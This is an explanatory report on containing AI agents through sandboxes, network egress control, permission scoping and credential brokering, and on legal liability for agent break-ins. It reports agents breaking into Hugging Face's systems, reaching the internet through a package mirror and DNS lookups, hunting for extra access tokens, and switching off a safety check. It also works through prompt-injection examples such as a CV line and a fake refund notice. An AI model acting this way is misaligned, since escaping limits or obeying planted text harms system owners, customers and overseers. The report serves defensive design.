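# Containing AI agents: sandboxes, permissions, and whether fines or liability should enforce them

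## AI agents, containment and the ways a rule can be enforced

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. It needs access to real systems to be of much use. Containment is the set of technical limits that keep an agent to the systems and actions someone has authorised, and a containment failure happens when the agent gets past those limits. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer (some laws and bills say "operator") is the company or person that runs the agent and gives it access. One company can be both developer and deployer.

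On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. It published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August. Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported break-ins by their own models. By late September, Congress was making inquiries and lawyers doubted whether laws written for human hackers could apply to the companies, according to Tucker (2026) in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*.

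### One task, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness, which is the software around the model, runs this loop. It gives the model instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The model only produces text, and the harness must act on that text before any file changes or any server receives a request.

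Take a request that ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* uses as an example, "fix the bug in the auth module", the auth module being the part of a program that handles logins. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes its harness from the inside. The task runs roughly like this:

1. The programmer starts the agent in a project folder. The harness is an ordinary program running under the programmer's account, so unless something narrows its reach it can do whatever the programmer can do on that machine. Settings determine which folders it may write to and whether its commands may use the network. This is the first grant of authority and usually the largest.
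2. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the rules on when to ask permission, and the request itself. Each tool on the list is a further grant. The prompt also describes the sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent's code can read, change or connect to. That description merely informs the model. The restriction itself has to come from software outside the model.
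3. The model returns a tool call, perhaps a command to print a file. The harness runs it, refuses it or asks the programmer, and a click on "approve" grants authority in the middle of the task.
4. The harness adds the command's output to the prompt and queries the model again. That output can contain text written by strangers, such as a comment in a downloaded package.
5. The cycle repeats as the agent runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. Installing a missing package takes network access. Publishing the fix to a shared repository takes a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may enter. Often the credential is already lying on the machine, and the programmer never consciously gave it to the agent.
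6. The model produces a closing message instead of a tool call, and control returns to the programmer.

Products differ mostly at the third step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that lets some actions through without a human approver. The harness allows file reads and edits inside the project folder, while shell commands and web requests go to a second model for approval, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic made this mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026).

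The Codex sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool. Bolin writes that tools the user connects from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. A programmer who locks down the sandbox and then adds a database connector has therefore given the agent authority that the sandbox does not restrict.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that an agent is best understood as a model operating inside a harness, and that its degree of autonomy is a harness setting that can be adjusted for each task and tool. This matters for any argument about responsibility because a person or company chose almost every grant in the list above and could have configured the software differently.

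### Least privilege and complete mediation

The principles for judging those choices date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight for the design of secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Discussions of agents rely mostly on two of them. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits how far the damage from an error can spread and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards, though it does not prevent the error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

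An agent can satisfy one principle and fail the other. The agent with the unguarded database connector fails complete mediation, however strict its sandbox is.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its maker can list the permissions it needs at installation, but an agent learns its task only when the user types a request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a code-sharing site, saying that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box, with no other access to the site or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the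 right policy changes, and by then the agent's working text includes whatever strangers wrote on the page. Software that infers the new policy from that text could infer it wrongly, or an outsider could steer it.

Christodorescu and colleagues think the model itself cannot be the checker. A check that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests (their illustrative figure) leaves 1% for an attacker to search for, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule. Pirch and colleagues reach a similar view by treating the model as an untrusted user of an operating system and the harness as the kernel, the core program that controls access. They tested four open-source agents that people run on their own machines and extend freely. All four ran their file-access controls at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. The finding may not apply to managed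 coding agents, which the researchers left out because their makers control them more tightly.

### Why an agent oversteps

A program can misuse authority that it properly holds. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and someone named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

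The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, but the user did not. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using when it wrote to a file. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority from more than one source can use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. A user could then give the compiler access only to files the user was already allowed to write to.

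An agent is a deputy of this kind, but no one has found as clean a remedy for it. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. SQL injection, the older attack in his title, uses an ordinary web form to pass commands to a database, and programmers learned to stop it by making the database keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything that came before. He therefore calls these models "inherently confusable", doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate the problem, and advises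 designers to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the agent has. In the bug-fixing task, a comment in a downloaded package could lead the agent to send the programmer's keys to a stranger.

Often there is no attacker. In one entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name on a shared computing cluster, which could have belonged to somebody else. The agent misunderstood its instructions or misjudged how many people its action would affect, and a more exact request would probably have prevented the mistake.

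In other entries, the request was clear enough, but the agent took a forbidden route to fulfil it. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with the check switched off. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" and finds it hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving taken a little too far. The July break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious. OpenAI found written reasoning in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued.

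Some cases do not fit neatly into these categories. Anthropic lists the deletion of some remote code branches as overeager, though it began with a misread instruction. It also names a fourth possibility, a model pursuing a goal of its own, which it had not seen in practice when it described auto mode. OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test, which fits the description of taking a forbidden route, but some of them drifted from their own tasks into gathering access for other agents, which is harder to classify.

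The classification may not matter much to an engineer, because blocking an action works whatever its cause. This is the main advantage of containment over trying to train every bad tendency out of a model. The classification matters more for assigning blame. An outsider is to blame for an injection, while a misunderstanding may be the fault of whoever wrote the instructions. An agent that takes a forbidden route raises questions about how the developer trained the model and why the barriers failed.

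### Who sets the limits in training, evaluation and deployment

During training, the developer controls everything. OpenAI, for instance, runs many of its models' actions in sandboxes (virtual computers in the cloud) and cuts off internet access for some tasks. No customer is involved, and outsiders can rarely see how good the limits are.

Evaluation before release can divide that control between organisations. Developers hire outside firms to build test environments, and they switch off some safeguards to find out what the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the evaluation partner's environment provided it, and neither organisation knew. The models treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise, at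 least at first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a model live internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions.

The deployer chooses the agent's tools, credentials and network access, while the developer supplies the model, the default settings and any monitoring that runs on its own service. Contracts may then change who bears the consequences. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points to one large provider whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can settle which of the two companies pays, but it doesn't bind the owner of a server that the agent broke into, who never signed it.

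Released products had more protection than the models under test. OpenAI concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production guardrails would have flagged the July activity as unsafe, and Anthropic concluded that its release safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Each company is judging its own product, but if they are right, a law that applied only once a model reached customers would not have covered these incidents.

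### Duties, fines, compensation and prosecution

If the bug-fixing agent finds a stray key in a settings file and uses it to enter another company's server, the server's logs will point to the key's owner. Security engineers call the entity that holds an authorisation a principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as the "unit of accountability". Because the agent used the owner's identity, the logs are not enough to determine who should answer for the break-in. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," says Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, quoted by Keith (2026) in *Panel*.

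The law can impose a duty and check compliance before any harm occurs. A regulator might require a developer to test whether its sandbox has a hidden route to the internet, and send an inspector to confirm the result. This works only if someone knows in advance which precautions matter and inspectors examine the machines themselves. An inspector who read only the paperwork would have mistakenly believed, as Anthropic and its evaluation partner did, that their environment was sealed.

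A fine is a penalty paid to the state for breaking such a rule. A company can be fined even if its failure hurt no one, and if someone was hurt, the money does not go to them.

Civil liability is the duty to compensate people one has harmed, which they enforce by lawsuit. The usual ground is negligence. The server's owner would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer whom Tucker interviewed, compared the companies to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. His comparison is an argument from negligence, because the owner's fault is leaving the cage unlocked. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took reasonable care. The traditional common-law rule for tigers is strict in this way, so the keeper pays even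 if the cage was sound. Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability, and could apply if a court accepts that an AI system is a product and finds it defective or its warnings inadequate.

A victim also has to know about a break-in before they can sue. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

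Criminal liability is the state's power to prosecute and punish. Prosecutors must usually prove that the defendant acted intentionally or knowingly, though recklessness is enough for some offences. Kiran Raj, a former US Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent "may intentionally be doing something", it would be hard to attribute that intention to a company that never directed the agent to enter anyone's network. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought prosecutors did have statutes to use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

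One break-in can trigger several of these forms of enforcement at once. A regulator's fine does not ordinarily bar the victim from suing. In October, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on a bill before the US Senate that would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents.

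## Isolating an agent's code and network connections

Most of the technology for containing agents is older than the agents. It does two jobs, which *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats as two boundaries. The first separates the agent from the machine it runs on and protects that machine's files and programs. The second separates the agent from every other computer, which keeps the user's data from leaking out and protects other people's systems from the agent. An agent that cannot touch the host machine can still have unrestricted internet access.

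Suppose the bug-fixing agent is working on a Python project, and the tests need a package that the machine lacks. The agent runs an installer, which downloads the package from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and may run some of the package's own code during installation. So the agent has to connect to at least one package source, and it will run code written by people the programmer has never heard of.

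### From process limits to virtual machines

Without isolation, the installer has all of the programmer's access, including any login keys for other servers. Like every program, it sends requests, known as system calls, to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or send data. The lightest form of isolation restricts what these calls can do.

Linux has several tools for restricting a process. Namespaces hide other programs, files and network connections from it. Control groups (cgroups) cap how much processor time and memory it can use. A system-call filter blocks chosen requests to the kernel, and a newer feature, Landlock, confines a process to named folders and network ports. Apple's macOS has its own mechanism, Seatbelt. With limits like these, the installer could write to the project folder but not access the rest of the disk.

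All of this depends on a kernel that the installer shares with everything else on the laptop, and a flaw in it could give the installer control of the whole machine. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox made from these Linux features that isn't designed to protect against kernel flaws. For machines shared by mutually hostile users, the paper recommends a microVM instead (a small virtual machine, described below).

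Process limits are attractive because they are fast. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's start time on its developers' workstation and did not measurably slow a database. Common build tools ran unmodified once the developers gave them access to the temporary folders they use. Sandlock can also tighten the limits partway through a task. For example, it can let an installer use the network, then cut the connection when the test program starts, since tests often don't need it.

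A container combines namespaces, cgroups and system-call filters with an image, which is a packaged copy of all the files a program needs. The container looks to the agent like a separate computer on which it can install software freely, and the programmer can delete it afterwards. Docker is the best-known software for making containers.

A container still shares the host's kernel and depends on a runtime, the program on the host that sets it up. A flaw in either one can expose the host's files and any other containers there. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, points to a flaw in runc, a runtime that many agent sandboxes use, which let a specially made container reach the host's files until the maintainers patched it. Careless settings can also expose the host, even when the software has no flaw. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026),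 in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested models on 18 container setups with known weaknesses and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview saturated the test, although this does not show that it could escape a sound container.

In Wang and Zheng's tests, a trivial command took roughly a quarter of a second to start in Docker, about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. A database in Docker reached about 76% of its normal throughput. Wang and Zheng are promoting an alternative to Docker, and their figures come from one workstation. The startup delay adds up if an agent opens a new container for each of several dozen commands a minute, but it occurs only once if the agent keeps one container for the whole bug fix.

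gVisor, which Google developed, inserts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. It runs as an ordinary program and answers most of the container's system calls itself, so the installer has far less contact with the host's kernel. An attacker would have to get through gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host. Because the host's kernel is still underneath, *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface* ranks this below full virtualisation. The same work, *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), notes that gVisor lacks some system calls and therefore runs fewer programs than Docker, which is awkward for an agent that may need an unfamiliar build tool.

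How much gVisor slows an agent depends on the agent's work. In the deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. Neither mattered much to those agents, because they spent most of their time waiting for the model, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. The file overhead would probably slow a coding agent more, because installing packages and running tests involves a lot of reading and writing.

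WebAssembly is a portable instruction format into which programmers can compile their code. A runtime executes the code and gives it no access to files or the network except through functions the runtime provides. The code runs at close to normal speed, according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025). It shares the runtime and the underlying kernel with the host, and a flaw in the runtime would give the code whatever access the runtime has.

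WebAssembly is hard to rank by strength of isolation. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) presents evidence that its runtimes isolate resources less well than Docker in some respects. It also suits the example badly, because programs may need changes before they can run in WebAssembly, and the agent can't count on somebody having made them. It works better for small tools with a fixed purpose. IronClaw, one of the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, runs some of its tools in WebAssembly and gives them access only to the agent's working folder. Tools it calls through a separate tool server do not get this protection.

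A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, running on simulated hardware that the processor helps keep separate from the host. A flaw in that kernel exposes only the virtual machine, but a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, or in its simulated disks and network devices, could still expose the host. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, argued for this design in a talk on 1 July 2026, The Stack reported. He thought it made escape much harder but not impossible. The evaluations that went wrong at OpenAI later that month ran in containers, according to OpenAI, and agents also took full control of the virtual machine beneath the containers.

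Ordinary virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory, so microVMs simulate as little hardware as possible. Wang and Zheng give a start time of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda cloud service. They did not measure this themselves, but it is no slower than their figure for Docker. Other accounts put Firecracker's start time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine, starts more slowly than Docker according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, so the comparison depends on the product tested and what counts as starting. MicroVMs also need hardware support for virtualisation and can be inconvenient on a programmer's own machine. Users surveyed by Prasakis complained about setting up sandboxes and moving files in and out of them.

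Much of the time a coding agent spends waiting is for packages to load. *Readie* (2026) presents a system that keeps snapshots of containers with packages already in memory. Given a script, the system picks the smallest snapshot that holds most of what the script needs, clones it, runs the script in the clone and then destroys the clone. On 15,000 scripts, this reduced both the start-up delay and the total time. Another remedy is to keep a pool of sandboxes running in advance. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) discusses this approach for Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers. Speed also matters for safety, because a sandbox that serves one user after another can carry contamination between them. Every session should therefore have a new sandbox, which is practical only if new ones are available quickly.

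The ranking of these layers is based mostly on reasoning about their designs. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of the environments that agents run in and found that researchers almost never test isolation and access-control designs against one another on a shared benchmark. Prasakis accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers but leaves open how microVMs compare with Seatbelt, whose rules the kernel enforces. That comparison depends on which attacks are being considered.

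### Controlling where the agent can connect

An agent in a microVM with an ordinary internet connection can still send the project's source code to a stranger or probe another company's server. Egress control limits which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. Researchers have given it less attention than isolation, and it is the main subject of only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's review.

The usual starting point is to block all connections and then approve particular destinations. A list of forbidden destinations tends to be incomplete, since nobody can name every bad one in advance. Lists of forbidden commands have a similar problem. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, an automated test of 1,709 published command lists, in which researchers found between 69% and 98.6% of the lists fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

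Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source system that denies by default. The installer's request would pass through it roughly like this:

1. The microVM has no network card. Its only links to the outside are a few channels to software on the host, and one of them leads to a proxy, a program that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. An installer that tries to go around the proxy reaches nothing.
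2. The installer asks the proxy for PyPI. The proxy compares the name and port with the list of approved destinations. The system's ready-made list for Python has two entries, the index itself and the server that stores the package files.
3. The proxy looks up the numerical address and refuses to connect if it belongs to the host, a private network or the cloud provider's internal services. Otherwise it connects to the exact address it has just checked, so nobody can point the name at a different machine in between.
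4. Before forwarding any encrypted traffic, the proxy confirms that the server name in the opening message matches the one the installer asked for.
5. If the agent wants an address that is not on the list, the request waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it. The proxy does not look up the name until then, because even a lookup sends information to outside servers.

In September 2026, Ghosh notes, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through domain name system lookups, which the network filter did not cover.

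Tracekit Box is an early version that passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but its own developer ran them. Ghosh also acknowledges that the proxy controls which addresses the agent can connect to, not what it sends, which the proxy can't read on most encrypted connections anyway. This matters when one approved address hosts many things. Sandlock can also restrict the type of request and the part of a site it goes to. To do this for encrypted traffic, the sandbox has to trust a special certificate that lets the proxy read everything, which adds another piece of software that has to work correctly.

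The rules also have to cover every channel. An agent may have a browser, an email account and a messaging app as well as a command line, and filtering one of these leaves the others open. Of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, two had no network filtering, and IronClaw restricted its tools to a list of approved addresses. Only NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, filtered all of its connections.

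### Reaching the internet through a permitted service

Many organisations don't let their sandboxes contact PyPI directly. Instead, they run a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of packages. When the installer requests a package the mirror lacks, the mirror downloads it from PyPI, stores it and sends it to the sandbox. The sandbox then needs access to only one internal address, and none of its own traffic goes to the internet. In theory, this is stricter than a proxy with a list of approved sites.

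But the mirror, like Hardy's compiler, takes requests from the agent and has access the agent lacks, in this case an internet connection. The arrangement works as long as those requests can only name packages. If a flaw or an overly permissive feature lets the agent decide what the mirror fetches, the agent can in effect use the mirror's connection. This happened to OpenAI, whose agents had no direct internet access but reached the internet through the mirror it had given them for installing software.

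An approved service can let data out of a sandbox even when the service works as intended. Ghosh warns that the public servers for Go programming language packages fetch material on the caller's behalf, so they can relay information from the agent's working folder elsewhere. Many lists of approved destinations include code-sharing sites because agents need to download from them, but these sites also accept uploads from anyone with an account. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October that researchers had found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that could let an agent send data to an unapproved server through an approved one.

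A sandbox with "no internet access" may still reach the internet through the services it can contact. To find out what a sandbox can reach, someone has to list every service it may contact, then everything those services can contact, and so on. An inspector who checked only the sandbox's own firewall rules would have passed OpenAI's setup. OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access.

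One way to end the chain is to remove the mirror's own connection. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents don't need a caching proxy to get software, because they could ask a person or another agent to put the packages in a read-only location. *Agent Sandboxing*, by the agent developer OpenHands, recommends a private registry that holds only the necessary packages, with a firewall that drops all outbound traffic. OpenHands reasons that if such a registry is compromised, the agent fails but does not escape. That holds only if the registry has no route out, including through other machines on the internal network, and confirming this requires tracing the connections again.

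### One installation under three configurations

The table applies these choices to the Python package. The names of the configurations are only labels for the example.

| Configuration | What it allows | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Open:** a container on the laptop, holding the project folder, with an ordinary internet connection | Packages from any source; sending data to any address; contact with other machines on the local network | Access to the laptop's other files and programs, as long as the kernel, the runtime and the settings are sound |
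| **Filtered:** a microVM whose only way out is a proxy that approves PyPI's two hosts | Any package on PyPI; anything else those two hosts will do for a visitor | All other addresses, direct name lookups and the local network; direct use of the laptop's kernel |
| **Sealed:** a microVM that can reach only a private registry with no route to the internet | The packages that someone has put in the registry | Every other package and every outside address |

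The configurations differ in how much harm a malicious package can do. Language models sometimes invent a plausible package name, and an attacker may have published malware under it. In the open configuration, the agent installs the malware, which can read the project and send it anywhere. The filtered configuration also allows the installation, because the malware is on PyPI. The malware can still read and damage the project, but it cannot contact its author's server directly. In the sealed configuration, the installation fails unless the person who stocked the registry included the same package by mistake.

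The sealed configuration is the hardest to work with. Packages depend on other packages, and an agent often finds out what it needs only after it has started. Each missing package causes a failed installation and a wait for somebody to add it. The programmer may lose patience and switch to a less restrictive configuration, and an overeager agent may look for another way to finish the task.

None of the three stops the agent from returning harmful code. The finished bug fix leaves the sandbox by design, and the programmer will run it on a machine with full access. To address this, Tracekit Box returns the work as a list of changes and decides on each file before writing any of them. Changes to files that control automated processes, such as the scripts that run whenever someone publishes new code, require the user's explicit consent.

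### Who supplies the sandbox

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compared four vendors whose platforms other companies use to build agents: OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon (Bedrock) and Google (Vertex AI). It found a first-party sandbox only at OpenAI, whose Sandbox Agents product gives an agent an isolated environment with files, a command line and installed packages, and can save and restore its state. The other three left the sandbox to the customer. Amazon provided permission controls. Anthropic supplied a sample Docker setup for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, but it provided only interface definitions for its command-line and text-editing tools, so customers had to build the environment where the commands would run.

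The count of one against three depends on what qualifies as supplying a sandbox. Ansari's own entry for Google lists a code-execution service with usage limits for its sandbox environments, which seems to be a sandbox. Ghosh notes that Anthropic also publishes software that confines an agent on the user's machine and filters its connections by domain. The customer still has to install and configure it.

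Finished coding agents usually come with their own sandboxes. According to Prasakis, those in Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini and Grok Build rely on operating-system or language-level limits rather than a separate kernel. Such sandboxes are quick and need little setup, but a flaw in the host's kernel would defeat any that share it.

This division of labour affects who could comply with a containment rule. A company that builds an agent on Bedrock, for example, chooses how to isolate it and whether its network is open, filtered or sealed. A duty only on developers would not cover those decisions, while a duty on deployers would cover many people who have never consciously made them. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran their agents in a sandbox. The survey was informal and covered professional contacts, a Zurich startup community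 and Georgia Tech students. Some respondents may not have counted a sandbox that came with the product. Such a group is, if anything, likely to be more careful than average.

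## Limiting an agent's permissions and credentials

A sandbox can keep an agent away from systems it shouldn't use, but it can do little to stop the agent from misusing a system it needs. Suppose an online shop's agent answers complaints and issues refunds. The sandbox has to let it connect to the refund service, and a rule based on network addresses cannot block fraudulent refunds without also blocking proper ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns of the same problem with sandboxes that permit outgoing email.

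Controls therefore have to limit each action an agent takes with the access it properly holds. Permission scoping means granting an agent only the tools, data and actions that its current task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the job into five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it picked, what values it passes to that tool, how much of the output it gets back, and how much authority it can hand to another agent.

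### A policy for a refund agent

A policy for the shop's agent might look like this. The software that carries out the tool calls checks each one against the table, and the model cannot change the result.

| Tool | Allow when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | It is the ticket assigned to this session | Block |
| get_order | The order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket | Block |
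| issue_refund | The order is the one on the ticket, the amount is no more than the customer paid and no more than £100, and the money goes to the payment method on file | Ask a member of staff if only the £100 limit fails; otherwise block |
| send_reply | The recipient is the email address on the customer's account | Block |
| Any other tool | Never | Hide and block |

Two tickets arrive, each from a customer who says a £38 kettle was cracked. The second also contains a fake notice from the shop's finance team, with instructions for the assistant to send £380 to a new bank account and email the customer list to an auditor. In the worst case, the model treats the whole notice as genuine.

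| Ticket | The agent's call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Read the ticket | Allow |
| Ordinary | Look up the kettle order | Allow: it is this customer's order |
| Ordinary | Refund £38 to the card on file | Allow: within every limit |
| Ordinary | Reply to the customer | Allow |
| Injected | Read the ticket | Allow: the rules do not examine the text, so the planted paragraph gets in |
| Injected | Look up the kettle order | Allow |
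| Injected | Refund £380 to the new account | Block: wrong amount and wrong recipient |
| Injected | Refund £38 to the new account | Block: wrong recipient |
| Injected | Export the customer list | Block: not an approved tool |
| Injected | Email the order history to the "auditor" | Block: wrong recipient |
| Injected | Refund £38 to the card on file | Allow, even if the kettle is fine |

The last row shows the limit of the approach. The policy can't verify that the kettle is cracked, so a customer who lies convincingly will get the £38. It also checks each call separately, so a thousand false claims of £38 would all pass unless the refund service tracks the total and stops at a daily cap.

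### Choosing which tools the agent can see

An agent that issues refunds never needs to export the customer list, so the simplest precaution is to leave the export tool out of its prompt and refuse any call to it. Models don't reliably pick the least powerful tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

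The list of visible tools can also change during the task. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) give every tool a risk level and hide a risky one until it is the next step on the best route to the goal and a trusted source has supplied the authorisation. The refund tool, for example, would stay hidden until the order system confirmed that the customer owns the order.

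Their software adds up a score for each possible chain of steps and picks the chain with the lowest total. Each step scores 1 plus λ times its risk, where the risk is 0 for reading, 1 for a reversible change and 4 for something irreversible such as a payment. At their default λ of 2, an irreversible step scores 9, so the software will use a much longer chain of safer steps to avoid one. If no authorised route exists, it exposes no risky tool and requests outside help.

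Once the refund tool is visible, though, the agent can call it with any amount and any recipient. Many developers add no further limits. The agent frameworks examined in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) included controls over which tools an agent had, but by default they did not check whether the agent was authorized to make each call.

### Rules on what the agent passes to a tool

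*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for rules like those in the refund table. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, under conditions such as a maximum amount or a set of permitted recipients. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule is refused. The agent gets a message explaining any refusal, so it can carry on with the rest of its task.

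Progent uses a language model to fill in the details of the policy for each task. The model drafts a policy from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside, and it proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, a logic solver, compares the old and new policies. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it permits no call that the old one didn't. For example, after the agent looks up the kettle order, the refund limit could drop automatically from £100 to £38. Adding a new recipient would widen the policy, so it needs approval, either from a person or under a rule the user set earlier. An attacker who fools the drafting model can get it to propose a wider policy but can't put that policy into effect unnoticed, unless the user has chosen to approve everything.

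### Labels and mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, an administrator labels programs and data and sets rules that the programs cannot change. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply this to agents in a system called SEAgent. They label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. The system then graphs how information moves between users, agents and tools, and looks for forbidden paths. If a tool returns unfiltered outside text, one rule blocks any path from it to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change.

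In the shop, that rule would block every refund, honest or fraudulent, because the agent always reads a stranger's message before it pays. SEAgent also accepts conditions on what the agent passes to a tool, so the shop could write a narrower rule. Or it could have the system ask a person instead of refusing. The broad rule suits an agent that rarely has to act on what strangers write. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Progent blocks it, so forgetting a rule is more dangerous in SEAgent.

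### Tracking where data came from

The refund table works because the shop knows in advance where the money should go. Often the right value turns up only during the task, and then it is more useful to check where the value came from. CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second reads the outside text and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

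For the kettle, the program would look up the order, have the second model judge whether the message reports a fault, and then refund the amount in the order record to the payment method listed there. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tests several defences, uses CaMeL policies that accept a recipient or an amount only from trusted fields. Under such a policy, the interpreter would refuse the new bank account because it came from the customer's message. The planted paragraph also couldn't add a step, because the first model wrote the program without seeing it. The paragraph could still lead the second model to report a fault that doesn't exist, and the program would again refund £38 to the right card.

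### Credentials for one user, one task and one service

All these checks work only if the agent must act through the tools they cover. The shop's key for its payment provider can probably refund any order. If the agent can read a file containing that key, it could contact the provider directly and bypass the policy. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, observes that companies usually give an agent a fixed set of credentials for everything its role might require. He bases his alternative on the principle that a credential "that does not exist in an agent's context cannot be misused".

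*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) places a broker between the agent and the user's accounts. The broker keeps the real credentials, which the agent never sees. It works out the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan, asks the user to approve any new ones, and gives the agent a token for that session only. When the agent makes a call, the broker checks the token and attaches the real credential before forwarding the call to the service.

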